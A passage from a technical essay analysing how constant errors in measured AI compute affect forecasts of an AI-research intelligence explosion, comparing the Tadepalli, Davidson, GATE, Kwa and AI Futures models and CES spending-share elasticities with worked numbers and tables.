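The software level has no natural units, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. If we defined the level as A² instead of A, all three exponents would be half as large, but the model would describe the same research and progress, and the ratios η/β and μ/β would not change. This is a bigger change of units than a constant error causes, because squaring A doubles its growth rate, while multiplying A by k does not change it.

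As in the derivation of r for the Forethought model, steady growth lets one replace the exponents with growth rates that one can observe:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = g_H / ((1−σ) g_R)

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_H is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is again the growth rate of research effort. A rate of 0.92 is 92 log points a year.

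Tadepalli sets g_R to 0.86 a year, the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. The baseline for g_E is 0.92, a weighted average of one estimate from the prices of AI models (weight 1/2) and three from training (1/6 each). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to increases in training compute, which would not be possible in an explosion with fixed hardware.

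Converting horizons into shares of tasks requires knowing how research work divides between short and long tasks. Among METR's tasks above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The human-only share shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 a year. Dividing this rate by (1−0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45.

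A constant error in compute changes none of this, because the 46% depends on training compute only through its growth of 4.5 times a year and does not depend on the level of inference compute.

### What the simulations found

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the six inputs. The efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of draws and the capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded one in 49% of draws, slightly more than if they were independent, because slow growth in research effort raises both. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

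Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Other work also suggests that efficiency is the weaker of the two. Cunningham and colleagues treat improvements in inference efficiency as a separate feedback loop, which they judge to be weak at present. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the gains between generations of models mainly to a wider range of achievable tasks and better reliability, and less to efficiency. In Tadepalli's terms, though, better reliability on the same task is partly an efficiency gain.

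Using staff growth for g_R was reasonable while AI did little of the research, but it won't work for much longer. Until June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Dividing this faster progress by staff growth will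 overestimate both returns, because the staff figures leave out the AI labor that helped produce it.

### The same cancellation in labor time

The time horizon is measured in human labor rather than compute, but a constant error in it cancels in the same way. The 50% success standard is arbitrary, and a company might want its AI to succeed on 80% of attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% than at 50%. But the horizon doubled every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%, a difference well within the margin of error. Tadepalli describes the two doubling times as identical and concludes that the choice of standard doesn't matter, because only the growth rate enters the capability returns.

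The cancellation depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results, in which the log odds of success fall by b for each unit of log task length. The odds are even at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon, so the two horizons differ by a factor of 4^(1/b). For a factor of five, b is 0.86. If newer models had steeper curves than older ones, the factor would shrink over time and the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon. In Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, which fixes the factor at 3.1 for every model.

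Kwa and colleagues trust the trend in horizons more than any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would lengthen all the horizons together. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the date at which AI reaches a given task length by only 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at 207 days per doubling.

The level of the horizon still affects the share of tasks that AI can do now. Moving from the 50% standard to the 80% standard makes the horizon five times shorter. Under Tadepalli's assumption about task lengths, this multiplies the share of work that only humans can do by 5^1.31, or 8.2, so a share of 5% becomes 41%.

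The cutoff can also affect the capability returns, because the exponent of 1.31 applies only above four hours. The exponent fitted to all tasks longer than one hour is 0.52, which would reduce the returns from 3.45 to 1.37. An AI model with a 50% horizon of ten hours might have an 80% horizon of only two hours, where the lower exponent may fit better. Both exponents are uncertain, because Tadepalli has only 15 timed tasks longer than four hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

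### When automating more tasks stops helping

Whether further automation helps a company right now does depend on the level of compute. Automating more tasks raises research effort only while α is below

X/(L+X)

Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks and supplies as much labor as the company's 100 researchers, so X = L and the threshold is 0.5. If the researchers all worked on the other 40% of tasks, each of those would get more labor than each automated task. The company does better by moving 20 researchers to the automated tasks, so that every task gets equal labor. Research effort is then 200, and it stays at 200 if AI learns to do more tasks, because the total labor hasn't changed.

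With three times the compute, X = 3L and the threshold is 0.75. At 60%, the chips' labor is still concentrated on too few tasks, and automating more of them helps. The figures below use σ = 0.61:

| | X = L | X = 3L |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, X/(L+X) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Research effort with 60% of tasks automated | 200 | 365 |
| Research effort with 75% of tasks automated | 200 | 400 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 |
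| Capability returns | 3.45 | 3.45 |

An outsider who overestimates compute by a factor of three, and uses an outside level to convert it into researchers, would get the right-hand column when the left-hand one is true. They would expect a 10% gain from automating more tasks when there is none. But they would be right about whether progress accelerates in the long run, because the returns are the same in both columns.

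The mistake about automation is also temporary. At Tadepalli's baseline rates, the human-only share shrinks by 1.16 a year and X grows by 0.92. Starting from 60% automation and X = 3L, the automated share passes the threshold after about 14 months. From then on, as with a company that started with X = L, only more AI labor helps, and if compute is fixed, that labor has to come from efficiency.

Estimates of X vary by more than a factor of three. If a day of agent time is worth a day of a researcher's work, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-days per human day gives a threshold of 0.76. If an agent-day is worth only a third as much, the threshold is 0.51. An agent-day could also be worth more, since METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If it is worth three researcher-days, the threshold is 0.90.

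A company that turned all its inference chips over to research would have a much higher threshold. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could deploy 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. Even if one company employed all of those people, 7 million AI workers would put its threshold at 0.999. If compute had been overestimated threefold, the true threshold would be 0.996. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the computing power of a human brain instead gives a workforce of only about 100,000 and a threshold of 0.91, which the same error would lower to 0.77.

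### Efficiency inferred from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency rate. It inferred efficiency from what AI models cost to use, multiplying the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then estimating how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, that cost fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adjusting for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of 3.22 a year, which has a natural logarithm of 1.17.

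This method doesn't require knowing how much compute a model uses, but it assumes that prices follow costs. A seller's margin cancels like any other constant factor if it stays the same, but a shrinking margin looks like progress in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use open-weight models, because any company with chips can run them and undercut a seller who charges much more than they cost to run.

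The efficiency returns are so close to one that even a small change in margins matters. If the pooled rate fell by 0.1, from 0.92 to 0.82 a year, the returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.95 and would exceed one in about 46% of draws instead of 56%. The price estimate has half the weight, so it would have to be too high by 0.2 a year to have that effect. An error of that size would arise if sellers charged 37% above cost at the start of the 19 months and sold at cost at the end. A fall from a 20% margin to none would bring the returns down to one.

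Margins on closed models, which only their developers can offer or license, probably did shrink. When Gundlach and colleagues included these models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year rather than 4.6. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 11.7 with closed models and 4.7 without them. They attribute the difference to growing competition. If open-weight sellers' margins also shrank by the difference between the two GPQA figures, 0.14 a year in natural logs, the efficiency returns would be just below one.

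The hardware adjustment could move the result in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, so they divide the price decline by 1.43. Tadepalli describes the same adjustment as a 1.3-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give a price-based rate of 1.26 and efficiency returns of 1.12.

The choice of models matters far more than either adjustment. The factor of 3.22 comes from models that beat earlier ones on price or score when they appeared. With all open-weight models included, the factor is 0.85, meaning efficiency got slightly worse, and the returns would be about 0.3. Gundlach and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that buyers choose the cheapest model that is good enough, while many developers have other goals, such as speed. An AI company choosing models to run as researchers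 would presumably choose as those buyers do, so the selected models are the better guide. However, the 90% interval for their factor still runs from 1.54 to 6.75.

Measurements of electricity use show a similar split between the best models and the rest. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports no detectable trend over time in the energy that open-weight models use per benchmark point, but the best models used 5 to 32 times less energy per point than the oldest, depending on the hardware. Sellers' margins can't affect this measure, though it differs from the energy needed to reach a fixed score.

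Gundlach and colleagues also compare their threefold yearly gain with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured with hardware held constant. Spread over two years, the 3.1-fold gain is a factor of about 1.8 a year, which has a natural logarithm of 0.57. Using 0.57 in place of 1.17 would lower the efficiency returns to 0.72.

Some of the fall in prices may also have come from using more training compute. Developers can produce a model that is cheaper to run by training a small one for longer than usual or on the output of a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can make inference about ten times cheaper. With hardware fixed, a company could get these savings only by taking compute away from other uses.

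## Dates for automating AI research, from Davidson's 2023 model to the AI Futures Model

In Tadepalli's model, growth rates alone determine whether progress accelerates. To forecast when AI will automate AI research, a modeler also has to know the gap between today's effective compute and the effective compute that full automation requires. A constant error in measured compute shifts the estimate of today's effective compute. Whether it shifts the estimated requirement by the same amount depends on where the modeler got that estimate.

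In two models, from 2023 and 2025, the estimate of the compute needed to automate AI research is based partly on estimates of the human brain, and a threefold error in measured compute moves their dates by several months. In two newer models, it is based on what current AI systems can do, and the same error doesn't change the dates.

### A requirement anchored on the brain

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the level of software multiplied by the operations a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the run. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the cognitive tasks in the economy, including research on software and chips, so effective compute then grows faster.

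Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The requirement comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, which based its estimates on the compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Better software reduces the physical compute developers need, but the requirement as measured with 2020 algorithms stays at 10^36 FLOP.

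Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds a similar mechanism in a model of the world economy. Its requirement, also from Cotra, is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The simulation starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI can do 10% of tasks at first. Once effective compute E passes a threshold, the automated share α rises in a straight line with the logarithm of E:

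α = 0.1 + 0.9 × [log E − log(E\*/10^Δ)] / Δ

Here E\* is the requirement, logarithms are base 10, and Δ is the gap between the threshold and the requirement in orders of magnitude. With the default gap of 5.9, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. In GATE, developers can also compensate for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the trained model. At default settings, this can make up for a training run up to 2.5 orders of magnitude smaller.

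An error in measured AI compute changes neither requirement, so both are outside levels. The error does change the starting point, because both models set the software level to one in a base year, so effective compute is off by the same factor k as physical compute.

### The shift in the date

Suppose effective compute is E₀ today and grows at a steady rate g. It reaches the requirement when E₀e^(gt) = E\*, which gives

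t = ln(E\*/E₀) / g

A modeler whose figures are k times too high starts from kE₀ and gets

t′ = ln(E\*/(kE₀)) / g = t − (ln k)/g

The forecast is too early by ln k divided by the growth rate of effective compute. This shift does not depend on the size of the requirement, so it is the same for 10^30 FLOP as for 10^36 FLOP.

If physical compute grows 2.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency five times, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and g is ln 2.6 + ln 5, or 2.57. A threefold error moves the date by ln 3 / 2.57, or 0.43 years, which is about five months. The table also covers the larger errors that Epoch AI allows for in its less certain estimates, and a slower growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, which is about what Davidson expected.

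| Error in measured compute | Shift at 13-fold growth a year | Shift at 3.2-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 24 months |
| 31 times | 16 months | 36 months |

Davidson's published results fit the last column. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^36 FLOP moves the date of full automation from 2038 to 2044, and raising it to 10^39 moves the date to 2050. That is two years per order of magnitude, or 11 months for a factor of three, although Davidson also widened the gap between partial and full automation with each increase. In a separate set of simulations, lowering the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 moved the median date from 2043 to 2033, again about two years per order of magnitude.

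Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than Davidson's model assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave 2040 with its original settings and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for actual growth. The new growth rates moved the date by around a decade, far more than a threefold error in the level of compute could. GATE's median settings give 2034.

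The requirement is also much less certain than the compute figures. GATE's range for it spans eight orders of magnitude, and compute would take seven years to cross that range even if it grew 13-fold a year.

### The gap between 20% and full automation

Davidson's main question was how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or 10^36 FLOP compared with 10^32. He considered anything from ten times to 100 million times as much plausible.

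The evidence for this gap consists mostly of ratios, which a constant error doesn't change. For instance, GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which together make a factor of 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and test scores among humans, which don't use AI compute, suggest a smaller gap of about two orders of magnitude.

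A constant error therefore moves both milestones by nearly the same amount, so the time between them barely changes. Davidson first estimated this time at eight years by dividing four orders of magnitude by a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year. The full model, in which AI speeds up research along the way, gives five years. The median over simulations with uncertain inputs is about three years.

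The level of compute does affect those simulations in one way. Today's AI can't do 20% of cognitive tasks, so the gap must be shorter than the distance from today's AI to the requirement. Davidson discarded random draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. If measured compute was too high, today's AI looked closer to the 20% milestone than it was, and the rule discarded too many long gaps. Correcting the error would restore some of the lost 0.7 orders of magnitude.

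In GATE, the gap depends on measured compute by definition. Epoch AI sets it at 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between today's largest training run and the requirement. If that run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the distance is 10.8 and the gap is 5.9. If it actually used a third as much, the distance is 11.3 and the gap is 6.2. At 13-fold growth a year, automation would then begin to spread 2.3 months later than forecast and finish 5.1 months later, so the transition would take nearly three months longer.

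Both models use a second outside estimate, the compute needed to run an AI worker. For the hardest tasks, GATE uses 10^24 FLOP a year per worker, adjusted upward from an estimate of the brain's computing power. The 10^28 FLOP that GATE assumes were available for running AI in 2025 would support 10,000 such workers, or 3,300 if compute was overestimated threefold. An error of that size makes little difference to Davidson's dates, because he expects developers to have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of the AI by the time they can train it, and a third of that would still be plenty.

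### When growth speeds up before the date

The formula for the shift assumes steady growth. If growth changes, the shift depends on the rate just before arrival, because measured compute reaches the requirement when true compute is still a factor k short, and the shift is the time true compute takes to cover that factor. If AI's contribution to research has doubled g by then, effective compute grows 169-fold a year, and a threefold error moves the date by two and a half months. If growth has instead slowed to fivefold a year, the same error moves the date by eight months.

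This argument takes the path of growth as given, which is reasonable if the forecast of faster growth rests on an observed trend, such as how much AI already helps researchers. In Davidson's model, though, growth speeds up because effective compute is getting closer to the requirement, so a modeler with inflated compute figures would also expect the speed-up too early. The whole path shifts earlier by about ln k divided by today's slower growth rate, and acceleration does little to reduce the error in the forecast date.

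### A requirement inferred from current AI

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the time-horizon study, published a model with eight parameters in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its first equation is a version of the research equation, here with a constant δ written out:

dA/dt = δ [L/(1−α)]^((1−γ)λ) C^(γλ) A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−α) of labor, which is twice as much as without AI when AI can do half the tasks. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough never to delay the rest, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another.

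The second equation links automation to effective compute, CA:

α = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/(CA))^v)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads from there. The share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% without reaching it, so the model's milestone is 99%.

Kwa bases E₅₀ on two estimates for January 2026 rather than on the brain. The estimates are that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and asking around.

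Suppose measured compute is k times too high. Fitting δ to the fivefold growth of January 2026 cancels k in the first equation, as it does in the basic research equation. The second equation now contains E₅₀/(kCA). AI must still be able to do the same share of tasks in January 2026, so the fitted threshold becomes kE₅₀ and k cancels here too. Both equations therefore return to their original form and give the same automated share at every later date.

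Numbers make this easier to see. Rearranging the second equation gives

α/(1−α) = (CA/E₅₀)^v

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI can do 37.5% of tasks today and 1/v is 2.85. The left side is 0.6 today, 1 at the halfway point and 99 at the milestone. AI can do half of the tasks when effective compute is 4.3 times today's, and 99% when it is 2.1 million times today's. A modeler needs to know only these multiples. If today's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP, the halfway point is 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If today's effective compute is really a third of that, the halfway point is also a third as high.

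At 13-fold growth a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.1 million in 5.7 years, which gives a date of September 2031. Solving both equations step by step with the midpoints of Kwa's ranges gives a later date, early 2033, because compute and the workforce grow more slowly after 2029. The median in Kwa's simulations is 2032.

An error in estimating what AI can do today would change the date. At constant growth, 99% automation is 6.3 years away if AI could do 25% of tasks in January 2026, and 5.1 years away if it could do 50%. The date depends more on v, the speed at which automation spreads. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which puts 99% automation between 3.0 and 8.4 years away. METR likewise reports that slow automation and a high β delay the date most, while the other parameters have modest effects.

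### An error in the future growth of compute

Kwa assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029, and that the yearly factor then falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Observations from January 2026 cannot correct a mistake in that forecast.

If compute only doubles each year until 2029 and then follows Kwa's assumptions, the same midpoint values as before put 99% automation in early 2034 instead of early 2033, a delay of about 14 months. This happens even though compute is only 2.2 times lower than forecast at the start of 2029. A threefold error that had been present throughout would not have changed the date.

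Slower growth in compute delays automation in two ways. It directly reduces the effective compute of the largest models, and it leaves researchers with less compute for experiments, which slows software progress. In the example, the second effect is at least as large as the first.

The AI Futures Project found an effect of similar size in its own work. In its December 2025 model, coding is automated up to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*, and the project attributes about one of those years to slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce. Those growth projections may now be too low. In a later update, the project noted that it had not revised them since December 2025 and that one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, had since come to expect more investment in AI.

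### Compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and covers more stages than Kwa's. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automation of research as a whole comes later, when AI also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments.

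The original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. It estimates how the horizon has risen with effective compute, then extends that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. If every compute figure is three times too high, the estimated requirement is also three times too high, so AI reaches it on the same date.

The model's other compute inputs are mostly ratios:

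| Input | Ratio or level | Effect of a constant error |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of effective compute | Ratio | None |
| Effective compute required for an Automated Coder | Level, from the same compute series | None, because k is in both the requirement and today's figure |
| Division of compute among training, experiments and automated coding | Ratio | None if all three uses have the same k |
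| Slowdown if experiments had ten times less compute | Ratio | None |
| Coding work done by a unit of compute | Level | Small, and smaller still after refitting |
| Future growth of compute | Ratio | None, though an error in the growth rate itself does not cancel |

The model uses the coding work done per unit of compute to convert chips into AI coders, so k could still affect the results here. The effect is small because coding tasks are strong complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of one third. Suppose AI can do 30% of coding tasks and puts three times as much labor into each of them as humans put into each of theirs. The company then codes 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. If inflated compute figures raise that labor ratio from three to nine, the speed-up is 1.70. Fitting the model to the speed-up that people observe today removes some of this difference.

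A mistake in the growth of effective compute is more serious, and the AI Futures Project found one in its own calibration. The model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research. Once AI began to help, this assumption led the model to underestimate how fast effective compute was growing, and therefore how much of it each observed gain in capability had required. If an Automated Coder is four years away and g is really 2.57, but the calibration uses 2.2, the model would underestimate the remaining distance by a seventh and give a date seven months too early.

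The time horizon method also depends on a level set from outside its data, the horizon an Automated Coder would need, which is a judgment. If current horizons are measured as three times longer than they really are, the forecast is too early, by about six months if horizons double every four months. A threefold error in compute would shift GATE's date by about as much, but it has no effect on the date here.

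For this reason among others, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the requirement in 2026. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the project's forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest form of this method needs three numbers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

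That calculation doesn't use compute, so errors in compute can't affect it, but it depends on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while employees at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With the other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder is 44 months away if uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4.

### How far the forecasts moved in 2026

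The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had concluded that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. The next update, later that year, moved the dates only slightly earlier. By then all three methods for setting the requirement gave similar results, which Kokotajlo saw as some reason for more confidence.

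The model is most sensitive to the assumed shape of the horizon trend. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that this parameter alone "could change the date of automated coder from 2028 to 2049", and left time horizons out of the simpler model for that reason. Assuming that each doubling is equally hard, instead of easier than the last, moved Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast five years later, to 2034.

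The parameter has such a large effect because it compounds. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and the others take just as long, the total is 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 74 months.

The following table compares these effects with those of an error in compute. The rows come from different models and milestones, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

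| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Threefold constant error in compute, requirement inferred from current AI | None |
| Threefold constant error in compute, requirement from an outside level | 5 months |
| AI could do 25% of research tasks in January 2026, not 50% | 15 months |
| Compute doubles each year until 2029 instead of growing 2.6 times | 14 months |
| Kokotajlo's horizon doublings all equally hard | 5 years |
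| Doubling difficulty growth factor varied, as reported by Kwa | 21 years |

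## Limits from scarce compute, calculated from spending shares

The elasticities in the earlier models came from growth rates or from the slope of a regression, and a constant error in compute cancels out of both. But modelers often calculate the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute from the share of a company's research budget that goes to compute. That share depends on the levels of compute spending and payroll, so if the figure for compute spending is three times too high and the one for payroll is correct, the elasticity is wrong. The error can then change a model's conclusions about how fast software research could go with unlimited AI labor, and even about whether it accelerates.

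### Why an elasticity equals a spending share

Suppose a company spends $200 million on compute for experiments and $100 million on researchers. Then 1% more compute costs $2 million, and 1% more researchers cost $1 million. If the company has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whether it goes to compute or researchers, since otherwise the company would shift money between them. So 1% more compute adds twice as much research as 1% more researchers. If the two elasticities (the percentage increase in research from 1% more of each input) add up to one, they are 2/3 for compute and 1/3 for researchers, the same as the spending shares.

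Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. Let p be the price of compute and w the wage. A company that reaches a given research effort R at the lowest cost chooses C and L so that

p = μ ∂R/∂C and w = μ ∂R/∂L

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Multiplying the first equation by C and the second by L gives the company's spending on each input, and compute's share of the total is

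pC/(pC + wL) = (C ∂R/∂C) / (C ∂R/∂C + L ∂R/∂L)

If doubling both inputs doubles R, the denominator on the right equals R by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The right side is then (C/R) ∂R/∂C, the elasticity of R with respect to C.

The doubling condition is harmless because R is an index with no natural scale, and λ absorbs any departure from the condition. Cost minimization is a stronger assumption, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if a company doesn't quite achieve it, its spending reflects its beliefs about what each input is worth. A shortage of chips would be a bigger problem. If a company can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price, its last dollar of compute produces more than its last dollar of wages, and compute's elasticity is higher than its share of spending.

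The method is also common outside AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets the exponent on cognitive labor in technological research at 0.7 because labor makes up about 70% of US spending on research and development.

### Wrong operations and wrong dollars

If an outsider counts k times too many operations but knows the company's compute bill from its accounts, their estimate of the quantity of compute, C, is k times too high and their estimate of its price, p, is k times too low. The errors cancel when C and p are multiplied, so compute's share of spending doesn't change.

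The result is different if the outsider estimates the bill by multiplying chip-hours by a market price. A company with a long contract may pay $2 for an hour that the outsider values at $4. Compute spending is then twice too high at every date, while payroll, which comes from another source, is correct. Payroll is an outside level here. If s is the true share of compute and s′ the measured one, then

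s′/(1−s′) = k s/(1−s)

Overstating compute spending twofold raises a compute share of 0.5 to 0.67, and overstating it threefold raises the share to 0.75. The share depends only on the ratio of compute spending to payroll, so omitting employees' stock compensation from payroll has the same effect as overstating compute spending. A wrong exchange rate applied to both doesn't change the share.

Company accounts remove only part of this uncertainty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cost was $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. To calculate an elasticity, one also has to know how much went to research rather than to serving customers. A third would be about $3 billion and two thirds about $6 billion, so an outsider who knows the exact total could still be wrong about research spending by a factor of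 two.

### Why the share parameter needs units

In the CES function, R = [γ C^ρ + (1−γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), the elasticity of R with respect to compute is

γC^ρ / [γC^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]

This equals γ if ρ is zero or if C and L are the same number. Otherwise, γ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of C and L. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, gives the example of a goldsmith who combines 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, with a month of skilled labor at $4,000. Gold accounts for half the spending. If ρ is −0.5, γ is 10/11 when gold is measured in grams and 1/101 when it is measured in tonnes.

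The numbers are more extreme with compute. Suppose a company divides its spending equally between 10^26 FLOP and 1,000 researchers, and ρ is −0.2. Then γ is 0.99997 if C is measured in FLOP, and 0.28 if C is measured in units of 10^25 FLOP. Compute's spending share is 0.5 in both cases, so someone who mistook either value of γ for that share would be badly wrong about how much compute limits research.

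*Getting Normalization Right* (Cantore and Levine, 2011) compares such parameters to the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose value depends on the units of measurement. Data can't determine γ until the modeler states the units.

Economists solve the problem by normalizing the function, which Klump, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *The normalized CES production function*, define as fixing baseline values for the relevant variables. With a base year in which the inputs were C₀ and L₀, research effort was R₀ and compute's share of spending was s, the function becomes

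R/R₀ = [s (C/C₀)^ρ + (1−s) (L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Each input is now divided by its base-year value, so units cancel, and so does a constant error in counted operations. In the base year both ratios equal one, so compute's elasticity is exactly s. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004) applied this form to the American economy in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, using baseline values for output, inputs and income shares.

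Normalizing a CES function adds no assumption. Embrey points out that a CES function with no stated base point still has an arbitrary one, at one unit of each input. But normalizing doesn't correct errors in measured compute spending. The share s is still calculated from spending, so those errors make s wrong too.

### The ceiling on the pace of research

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to the common objection that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments that need compute. On this view, better planning gets more out of each experiment only up to a point. After that, adding more AI researchers doesn't help, and progress slows because new ideas take more experiments to find.

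Forethought puts this objection in terms of the CES function, with the pace of software progress as the output. It sets today's compute to one, which normalizes the function at the present, and asks what happens as AI labor grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, (L/L₀)^ρ shrinks toward zero. Only the compute term remains, and the pace approaches a ceiling:

R/R₀ → s^(1/ρ)

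With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. This calculation is the source of Forethought's estimate that unlimited superintelligent labor would make software progress about 30 times faster.

Economic estimates of ρ, mostly for labor and capital in other industries, run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. The share of 0.5 is an assumption that it makes throughout, and it calls this parameter less important. Yet the ceiling is very sensitive to the share when ρ is close to zero. At ρ = −0.2, a 1% increase in the share lowers the ceiling by about 5%. The last column below shows what happens if the true share is 0.5 and someone doubles compute spending by mistake:

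| ρ | Ceiling, share 0.4 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.6 | Share 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9,500 | 1,024 | 165 | 58 |
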